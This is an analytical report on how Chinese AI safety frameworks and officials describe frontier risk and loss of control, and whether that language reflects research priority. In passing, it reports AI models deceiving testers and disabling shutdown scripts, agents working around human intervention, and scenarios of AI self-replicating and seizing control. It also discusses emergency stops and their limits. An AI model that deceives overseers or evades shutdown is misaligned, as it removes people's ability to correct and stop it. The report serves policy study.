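# Frontier-risk language in Chinese AI frameworks and whether it reflects a real research priority

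## Who writes China's AI frameworks and what their key words mean

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the dangers of AI and how to limit them. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version each September since 2024. The framework is part of a growing body of Chinese policy writing on frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to plan a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It could also come from loss of control, when AI systems act outside effective human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or reverse.

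TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

The passage may reflect a worry that Chinese officials and engineers hold and want scientists to work on. It could equally serve a government that wants to look responsible abroad, or to have wording in place in case a remote danger becomes real. Observers disagree about which reading is right, and the passage alone is not enough to tell, partly because it is unclear whose view it expresses and partly because its key words have several meanings.

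### The bodies behind the texts

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", but only TC260's name appears on the cover. According to a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI. It also brought in two research and technical bodies from the cyberspace system, along with other institutes and companies. The 2025 version had a similar mix of contributors. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) notes that the acknowledgements in that version include leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. The wording therefore comes from a coalition of experts who wrote for a regulator, and attributing it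 to China's leaders requires a further inference.

Those leaders belong to the Party centre, which ranks above the ministries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to who handles AI in Beijing and Washington, describes two Party commissions. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the CAC, and the Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates large state programmes in AI and semiconductors. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries and issues economy-wide policy, such as the August 2025 "AI+" plan to spread the use of AI.

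The CAC has the most direct power over developers, because a company generally needs to pass the agency's filing and registration system before offering a generative AI service to the public. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. So content security, which means keeping material banned by Chinese rules out of AI output, is central to the work of the agency that guides the frameworks. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

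The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and many technical standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under MIIT, evaluates models and writes reports for industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles science policy, and it and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) are the main central funders of research through open calls. The officials who oversee the warnings therefore do not run the main grant programmes. If TC260 warned of runaway AI and the NSFC funded nothing on it, the reason could be insincerity or the ordinary separation between agencies.

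Two other ministries speak about AI risk. The Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence and threats to the state. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six main risks from AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of them was a threat to the security of the political regime. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity and the rank to direct the other ministries, and that it relies on outside experts. Asia Society also finds that no Chinese body yet has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. CnAISDA, the network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

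### What each kind of document commits anyone to do

Chinese AI policy comes in many forms, and a warning commits its issuer to more in some forms than in others. The table lists them roughly from most to least binding.

| Document | Who issues it | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope must obey; regulators and courts can enforce it |
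| Party decision | The Party's central leadership | Officials must turn it into policy; companies feel it through later rules |
| Five-year plan | The Party proposes it and the National People's Congress approves it | Ministries and local governments must pursue its goals, usually with wide discretion |
| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several together | Companies within its scope must comply or face penalties |
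| Standard | National standards bodies, with committees such as TC260 as drafters | Companies must comply if it is mandatory or if a rule relies on it; otherwise they may choose |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | Nobody; it recommends measures to developers, users and regulators |
| White paper or research report | A government office or a think tank such as CAICT | Nobody; it sets out a position or an analysis |
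| Speech | A leader or an official | Nobody in law, though officials treat a top leader's words as direction |

The table's order is a compromise between legal and political force. A Party decision can redirect every ministry in Beijing, but a company's lawyers will worry more about a departmental rule. The top of the table has a gap because China still has no general AI law. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

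The documents low in the table have the most detailed frontier-risk language. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first framework to a "toolbox" and reproduces a CAC statement that presents version 2.0 as a technical document of the standards committee. Version 3.0 sets broad tasks. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary by the state broadcaster's website 央广网, government departments should improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies should build safety requirements into every stage from design to withdrawal. A company that ignored this advice would break no rule unless another text imposed the same duty. Reports from the think tank CAICT carry even less weight. For example, its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) offers industry a plan of action on AI safety under CAICT's own name.

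A framework can still lead to firmer documents, such as standards. Sheehan and Singer report that, four months after the first version, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. TC260 also publishes practice guides, which fall between a standard and a framework. In TC260's draft guide for AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), the committee's secretariat classes the series as standards-related technical documents that offer guidance. It is therefore useful to check whether a frontier-risk passage has since moved into a firmer type of document, higher in the table.

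Speeches do not fit the ranking well. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would stay "always under human control", according to the English version, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Two months later TC260 placed the same list, in the same order, under the framework's principle on preventing loss of control. The committee seems to have copied Xi's wording, which makes it weaker evidence of what engineers think. Xi also seems to have borrowed from the committee. TC260 had already adopted the principle in September 2025, and Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" matches categories that the committee was using before the speech.

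### Anquan, control and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. On the cover of Framework 3.0, the official English translates it as "Safety" in the document's title and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" when the harm comes from a system's own failures and "security" when it comes from an attacker. Chinese officials also use *anquan* for political and social stability. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a single entry on AI-generated content covers the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security".

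The stock phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控) adds a second flexible word, *kekong*, "controllable". It appears in the preface to Framework 3.0 as part of a guiding principle from Xi's speech, which the foreign ministry's translators put into English as "secure and controllable". Elsewhere in the same English text they wrote "safe, secure and controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Depending on context, then, a translator could fairly render the phrase as any of these:

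- "safe and controllable", where people can direct and stop the system;
- "secure and controllable", where outsiders cannot break into it or tamper with it;
- "stable and under control", where the authorities can govern what it produces and how it affects society;
- "secure and in our own hands", where no foreign supplier can cut it off.

The last sense usually takes an extra word, *zizhu* (自主, "independent"). *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* (求是网), calls for computing infrastructure that is *anquan zizhu kekong* in a passage about dependence on foreign chips and software. Summarizing this in English as "safe and controllable AI" would make industrial policy look like AI safety.

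*Shikong* (失控), or loss of control, is an everyday word that can also describe a skidding car or an unruly crowd. In AI safety writing it has a narrower meaning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an event in which an AI evades its creators' control, acquires resources on its own, replicates itself and amasses power. Framework 1.0 includes a very similar scenario, in which a future AI tries to seize control from humans. But its entry on ordinary economic and social risks also refers to a "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" that endangers personal safety, property and social stability. A reader who knows only the English term might mistake this for a warning about a runaway model.

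Later texts still use "loss of control" in a broad sense. TC260's Framework 3.0 applies *shikong* to the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and to a single robot whose failure spreads through a group. In May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on agents that list "operational loss of control" (Reuters' translation) alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities.

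*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article on the *Qiushi* website (求是网), covers the widest range of risks. One paragraph on cross-border *anquan* risks lists deepfakes that stir up public opinion, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and frontier models that might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The meaning of *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), the term for what might bring about this last risk, is open to dispute. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese reactions to an earlier *Qiushi* article with the same warning, reports that it can mean the "intelligence explosion" of Western AI theory or, more loosely, an "intelligence burst".

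The confusion can also hide real concern about runaway systems, because some Chinese experts describe such systems in network-security terms. *如何给智能体划边界？* (肖, 2026) reports a November talk by Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, on what Fang calls "derivative security", in which agents take unauthorised actions although nothing in the technology is defective. Fang argued that an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get round it, even if it is not conscious. Researchers in London or San Francisco would call this loss of control. Fang traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results and can weaken the constraints on how a model reaches them.

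The surest guide to a passage's meaning is what it identifies as the cause of harm. If the cause is an intruder, the passage is about security in the narrow sense, and if it is rumour or public anger, the passage is about stability. The passage is about loss of control, as AI safety researchers use the term, only if the system does the damage through its own pursuit of a goal. By that test, there is little evidence that China's top leaders are concerned about loss of control. According to Arcesati, Xi's July speech was the first time he is known to have referred to *shikong* as a risk specific to AI, but she still found it unclear whether the leadership worries about alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people want. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using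 AI to tear society apart.

### Three senses of "research priority"

Whether frontier risk is a research priority in China depends on what "research priority" means, and people who disagree often have different tests in mind. The weakest test is whether Chinese researchers have funding to work on frontier risk. A harder test is whether it makes up a large share of AI safety work, compared with content security, privacy, robustness and other topics. A separate test is whether that share is growing quickly, which can be true even if it is small.

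Suppose a funder awards 100 AI safety grants each year, and the number dealing with loss of control rises from two one year to six the next. An optimist could accurately say that this share has tripled, while a sceptic could point out that 94 of the 100 grants still go to other work.

None of the three is the same as a priority for regulators. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low governance priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That ranking does not settle whether the risk is a research priority, because research on a distant danger may have to start long before any rule is needed.

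Share and growth both depend on what counts as safety work. A tally of every Chinese project on AI *anquan* would include content filters, network defence and data protection, and frontier research would look tiny by comparison. A search for *shikong* would return projects on malfunctioning robots and could miss work like Fang's. A fair count has to sort projects by the harm they study, whatever word appears in the title.

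## Three readings of the language and what each predicts

A count of research projects is useful only if the rival explanations of China's frontier-risk language predict different counts. The sincere-concern reading is that Chinese officials and experts believe the risk is real and want it researched. The diplomatic reading is that officials choose the language to influence foreign governments and China's standing in global governance. The hedging reading is that they are keeping their options open without committing to much.

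Most people who argue about this have a stake in the answer. An international agreement looks possible if Beijing is worried, while the case for racing ahead and denying China advanced chips gets stronger if it isn't. According to an article in The Wire China, American policymakers hear that there is little discussion of AI risk in China, and companies often use such accounts to lobby against stricter oversight at home.

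### The case for sincere concern

Chinese leaders and scientists have been warning about AI for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects a dozen examples, mostly speeches and declarations. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. In 2025 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

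MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to agree to halt the development of superhuman AI, which would require China's cooperation. Its list is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most of the speakers were addressing the United Nations, the World Economic Forum or an international conference, where speeches serve mainly diplomatic purposes. Several entries, such as Premier Li Qiang's call for a global governance framework, express a wish to help write the rules but no particular fear of the technology.

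A better argument rests on where the concern came from. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces it from senior scientists to the Party. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. The paper warned that without countermeasures, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Gao sits on several government advisory bodies and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Academics fill such bodies in China, so a worried professor there has a better route to policymakers than one in the United States. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about advanced AI as early as 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Both wrote before the first international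 AI safety summit, in November 2023, so neither was writing to impress a summit audience.

In July 2024 the concern seemed to reach the Party's top leadership, when a decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan notes that the clause appears alongside threats to public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity. An article in the *People's Daily* then called for research into "frontier safety technology". But the official explainer covered jobs, privacy and international norms, and Sheehan concluded that it was still unclear exactly which risks the Party had in mind.

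Sheehan works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and recommends technical exchanges on AI safety between the US and Chinese governments. Scott Singer, his frequent co-author at Carnegie, convenes unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts. Such work makes sense only if someone in China is worth talking to about AI safety.

### The case for diplomacy

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire writes that China's priority is to close an eight-month gap with the United States, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs. At the 2024 talks, according to McGuire, Washington sent technical experts, while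 Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

McGuire also notes that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They say Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which McGuire thinks taught American and Soviet leaders to take catastrophe seriously. McGuire recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls.

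McGuire has inside knowledge of the American side of these talks, but also advocates a policy that depends on the conclusion. The larger problem is that the evidence concerns China's willingness to accept limits. A government could believe that AI might escape control and still refuse terms that would keep its country in second place. McGuire grants that both countries have an interest in preventing a terrorist from using a model to build a biological weapon.

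A subtler version of the diplomatic reading does not require bad faith. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, argued in DigiChina's forum that Chinese models are now good enough for Beijing to seek global leadership in AI, and that a credible leader has to engage with concerns other countries share. Buyers in foreign markets may also care about those concerns. Lu's version explains why the language has grown stronger even though no foreign government has offered chips in exchange.

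Neither version fits the release of Framework 2.0 very well. Sheehan and Singer judge that its main audience was domestic, even though the framework traced its first edition to China's Global AI Governance Initiative and both editions came with an official English translation. They point out that the CAC released it during China's cybersecurity week, and that China took a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI, to the United Nations meetings a week later.

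CnAISDA fits better. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) ask whether the network is a serious commitment or "mostly talk". They find that its founders designed it mainly to represent China abroad, and that Chinese policy puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety. They also credit some members with real testing work. They would be more convinced that the commitment is serious if the network had a domestic role or if companies kept their safety promises.

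Even those tests need to be applied carefully. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of company commitments. A reader commented on their article that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had already reported on how it carried out the first round.

### The case for hedging

A government that thinks a danger is remote but possible can prepare for it with little effort by describing it in official documents, asking experts to watch for it and leaving binding rules for later. Lu's account of the past supports this reading. While Chinese models lagged behind, Lu writes, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority and thought regulating applications was enough. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy has swung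 between control and growth as China's view of its own technological and economic position has changed. If so, officials have good reason to keep stricter measures in reserve.

The CAC may also have a bureaucratic reason to hedge. According to Geopolitechs, the agency has been in no hurry to issue more binding law since its generative AI rules, and updating the framework each year helps it stay influential. A yearly list of risks also lets it avoid a conflict with ministries that want faster growth.

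In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control against speed. Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, on the side of speed. The latter two are central to the "AI+" plan, which aims for new devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A smaller group concerned with frontier risk includes scientists and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but Lee thinks it has much less authority than either camp. A general warning about runaway AI requires neither camp to give anything up, which is what one would expect if the warning were a hedge, but also if the people who believed it had little power.

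Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google head Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in technological competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists Schmidt and the group among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China. The view that Beijing cares more about political control than about runaway AI suits that outlook, though Lee acknowledges Chinese work on frontier risk.

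Hedging is the hardest of the three readings to refute, because almost any modest action is compatible with it. To be testable, it has to predict preparation that would distinguish hedging from mere talk, such as someone who monitors the risk, a threshold for action, or powers that officials could use at short notice.

### Does "loss of control" just mean control of information?

All three readings assume that the language is about AI systems. A sceptic could object that when Chinese officials worry about losing control, they mean the Party's control over what people read and say.

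Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. It examines AI safety standards that the CAC released in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. In sample questions sold as a supplement to the standards, a model is safe if it recognises advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a well-known Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standards.

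Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's work. Colville concludes that Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have been too quick to say that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, considered the objection after two weeks in China. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* summarise the answer as "incomplete rather than wrong". Labenz accepts that the Party wants social control but thinks Xi's speech at the World AI Conference was about more than that. (Labenz paid for the trip, and Anthropic sponsored the episode.) The speech alone isn't enough to establish what its words mean, and Labenz admits to not being fully qualified to interpret them. The Third Plenum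 decision is stronger evidence because it deals with AI-generated content in a separate section from AI safety. Sheehan is confident for that reason that the safety clause is not about content.

The two kinds of control are also connected. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Party's fears as AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". Leaders who want control over everything in the country have their own reason to dislike a machine that nobody can switch off. Colville's evidence is much stronger on priorities. A Chinese developer has to pass content tests before launch, and nothing in the Third Plenum clause gives loss of control the same priority.

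### What each reading predicts

The table sets out what each reading would lead one to expect. The last column marks where the predictions are too similar to help.

| Evidence | Sincere concern | Diplomatic | Hedging | Does it separate the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts for readers at home | Detailed warnings, with tasks for particular bodies | Little beyond what foreigners also see | Broad warnings, with powers or thresholds for later use | Partly: it tests the diplomatic reading best |
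| Texts for readers abroad | Warnings and calls for cooperation | The same | The same, perhaps vaguer | No |
| Funding calls | Dedicated grant lines that recur and grow | None, or projects chosen for foreign partners | Small exploratory grants, or a topic within a wider call | Yes |
| Staffing | Full-time researchers and testers with their own budget | Well-known figures and diplomats, with few staff | A small team that could expand | Yes |
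| Publications | Sustained work on hard problems such as deceptive models | Reports in English and joint statements | Surveys and risk monitoring | Weakly: academics can choose these topics without the state |
| Demands on developers | Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, with power to delay a release | Voluntary pledges, publicised abroad | Voluntary tests, plus emergency powers | Yes, if the demands bind |

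Voluntary pledges don't help distinguish between the three readings, because a government would welcome them whether it was worried, wanted good publicity, or was putting off a decision. A rising number of papers is similarly weak evidence, because Chinese researchers may be following an international trend.

The three readings also predict different timing. Sincere concern should grow after alarming technical results, diplomatic language should peak around summits, and a hedging government should get more serious as its own models improve. But in 2026 there were months of news stories about AI models "going rogue", Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI, and Chinese models approached the frontier, so stronger language in that year's documents fits every reading.

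### Why a grant tells more than a speech

Economists and political scientists use the term *costly signal* for an expensive act that someone would be unlikely to take without holding the stated belief. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the Chinese government held back the launch of ChatGPT-style services for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. The delay was expensive for Chinese companies, but it doesn't count as a costly signal of concern about frontier risk, because a government that cared only about political content would have imposed it too.

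Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point exact. It multiplies the starting belief in each reading by the probability of the evidence if that reading were true, then divides each result by the sum of all three. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the calculation for each piece of evidence starts afresh from equal belief in the three readings.

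| Illustrative example | Sincere concern | Diplomatic | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Probability of a speech on loss of control | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Belief after the speech | 34.6% | 34.6% | 30.8% |
| Probability of a dedicated grant line | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Belief after the grant line appears | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Belief if no grant line appears | 20% | 45% | 35% |

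The speech barely changes the probabilities because a leader would likely give it under any of the readings. The grant line is stronger evidence because a government interested only in appearances would seldom create one. The absence of a grant line is also informative, but less so, since it lowers the probability of sincere concern only to 20 per cent.

More speeches would not fix the problem. Counting ten speeches as independent evidence would leave sincere concern and diplomacy tied at about 43 per cent each, with hedging at 13 per cent. Real speeches are also less informative than that, because Chinese officials borrow one another's phrases. This is the main weakness of MIRI's list.

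Detailed technical discussion is harder to fake than a statement of concern. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says that American officials can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but that a long technical discussion often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. If Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety measures for chips, Sheehan takes that as a sign that they aren't serious and says the Americans should walk away.

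### Several motives in one state

Chinese views are more varied than the example implies. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Much of the Chinese technology and policy world was merely sceptical, about Amodei's motives or about whether a slowdown could work. In conversation, some influential policy experts expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response.

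Sheehan and Zhuang think the officials were mostly answering the attack on the Communist Party that came with the proposal, so their reaction may not mean that China rejects the whole idea. Different readings can therefore be true of different people. A scientist may help draft a warning out of fear, a regulator may publish it to be ready for a change of policy, and a diplomat may quote it abroad because it makes China look responsible.

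Even officials who believe the warning might not pay for research, partly because others are already doing it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect American companies to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can "piggyback on that work". Officials who agreed would see little need for a large research programme of their own.

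They may also trust the state to stop a dangerous system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting the system down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Labenz found similar confidence among officials and researchers, who seemed to believe they could recall a dangerous model within China by removing it from sale and pressuring cloud companies. Labenz thinks this is a blind spot, because no other government could do the same once copies had spread abroad.

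Fear of falling behind could also limit safety funding. Chinese policy advisers like to quote a Party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. An official could fear runaway AI and still decide to fund chips first. Any remaining safety money might well go to monitoring and emergency response, which a search for alignment grants would miss.

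## What the three safety frameworks say about loss of control

TC260 has changed its account of loss of control a great deal in two years. In September 2024 the committee listed it last of 26 risks, as something that might happen one day. A year later it added a principle on preventing loss of control. By September 2026 it was describing models that had deceived their testers and disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Its remedies have developed more slowly than its warnings, and neither appears much in the committee's more practical work.

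| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control appears | One entry, under "ethical risks" | A principle, an entry among risks to society, and an appendix | The preface, a principle, entries on models and cyberattacks, and the risks to society |
| How TC260 describes it | A future AI becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | Much the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Also as behaviour that existing models have shown |
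| Main countermeasure | Nothing specific; emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Human final say, circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response, plus an appendix on managing agents |
| Who should act | Developers, service providers and users | Those responsible for each stage of a system's life | Government on rules and monitoring; companies from design to withdrawal |

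### Version 1.0: a risk for the future

TC260's first framework lists thirteen risks from faults in the technology, such as biased algorithms and leaked data, and thirteen from its use. Loss of control is in the second group, alongside other ethical risks such as discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. The entry is a single sentence about an AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take power from people.

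The committee did not explain how a system would come to do this. It also included self-awareness in the scenario, so anyone who doubts that machines can become conscious could dismiss the whole entry. Fang Binxing later avoided this problem by arguing that an agent may try to get around human intervention without being conscious.

Under the same ethical heading, TC260 proposed two technical measures. One is to filter training data and check outputs so that AI does not discriminate. The other is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas with efficient emergency controls. Such controls might help if the software running a power grid malfunctioned, but they would do little about a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere. The committee also advises users in these sectors that AI should operate with human authorisation and remain under human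 control.

The treatment of weapons is much more concrete. Developers should keep sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training sets, and should be able to trace how customers use their systems. The drafters could evidently match a catastrophic risk with a practical step when they had one, so in 2024 they may have had none for a model that escapes human control.

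One general proposal in version 1.0 could have mattered for frontier models. TC260 suggested that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", and require safeguards throughout their life. This would cover a model because of what it can do, even if nobody had yet used it dangerously. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold.

### Counting the risks

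The number of entries on loss of control in version 1.0 is a rough measure of how much attention the risk received. Only the entry about AI seizing control describes a system that does damage by pursuing a goal, so the count excludes "loss of control" that results from improper use or outside attacks.

| Entries in Framework 1.0 | Number | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| All listed risks | 26 | 100% |
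| Frontier risks: loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks | 3 | 12% |
| Loss of control alone | 1 | 4% |
| Loss of control with its own technical countermeasure | 0 | 0% |
| Loss of control with its own research task | 0 | 0% |

The last row depends on a judgement about TC260's call for research on explainability, meaning the ability to work out why a system made a decision. TC260 says this research should help prevent harm from decisions nobody intended, and researchers who worry about runaway AI would welcome it. But explainability also helps a bank justify refusing a loan, and the framework lists a lack of explainability as a separate risk, so the research does not count here as a task specific to loss of control.

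The figures cannot show how much weight the drafters gave each risk. Poor labelling of training data and loss of human control over AI count equally in the table. The totals also depend on how finely the drafters divided each subject. In version 3.0, TC260 lists seven risks from data and four from models, but that doesn't mean it considers data almost twice as dangerous. Counting entries also doesn't show how much money or staff time goes to each risk, and a single safety measure may address several risks.

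A risk's share of the list is also a poor way to compare editions. Loss of control had become much more prominent by version 2.0, because the committee had also given it a principle and a place in an appendix. But Sheehan and Singer put the number of risks in that version at nearly thirty, so one entry on runaway AI would still make up about 4 per cent of the list.

### Version 2.0: a principle and an emergency stop

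The 2025 entry on this scenario, quoted in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), closely follows the 2024 wording. The committee added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first and that such an outcome "cannot be excluded".

Version 2.0 moved the scenario of AI competing with people for control into a new category. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that this third category covers the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. (Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to version 1.0, but that text has only two.) The scenario now appears alongside job losses, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

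Two other additions went further. One is a new principle that calls for trustworthy applications and for preventing loss of control. The other is an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer note that human control tops its list. Under the appendix, people should keep the final say at critical stages of a system's operation. For "extreme situations", the committee suggests circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, and "one-click control".

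The emergency stop was the first specific countermeasure to loss of control in the series, and it is fairly crude. It works only if somebody notices the problem in time, the system cannot interfere with the switch, and the stop reaches every copy of the model. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that other people run after downloading the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

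Version 2.0 discusses open models, and Sheehan and Singer describe it as the first authoritative Chinese treatment of their risks. The committee warned that flaws could spread from a base model to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The warning is still notable because Chinese companies publish many such models and the government has generally supported them.

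Two Chinese experts saw a larger change in the 2025 text. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called it a "major leap", according to Jiang. Wang argued that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework now covered humanity's long-term survival as well as familiar topics such as harmful content. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the text had made existential risks a policy consideration. Sheehan and Singer treat Hong's article as useful evidence of how influential scholars read the text, but not as a reliable guide to future rules.

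Hong's claim is a little too strong, since version 1.0 already included both weapons of mass destruction and an AI that seizes control. Even the advice to keep weapons data out of training sets, which Sheehan and Singer cite from version 2.0, appears in almost the same words in version 1.0. The change in 2025 was in how the document ranked loss of control.

Wang is a scientist from a laboratory that works on frontier safety, but the article is still some evidence of official thinking because the CAC published it on its own website. The regulator was evidently content for readers to see the framework as a response to threats to human survival. But its own announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, does not mention loss of control or the other extreme risks in Wang's article. It describes refined risk categories, methods of grading and a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for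 AI development.

### Would the five grades catch a runaway model?

Version 2.0 also introduced a scale for ranking risks, with five grades that SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The scale is meant to match the strength of the safeguards to the risk.

The scale suits a medical chatbot or a traffic-control system better than it suits a frontier model under development. Two of the scale's three factors concern use, and a model still in the laboratory has no customers and may have no fixed purpose. Such a model could score high for intelligence and low on the other two factors. Whether it would receive one of the top grades depends on how the final standard combines the factors.

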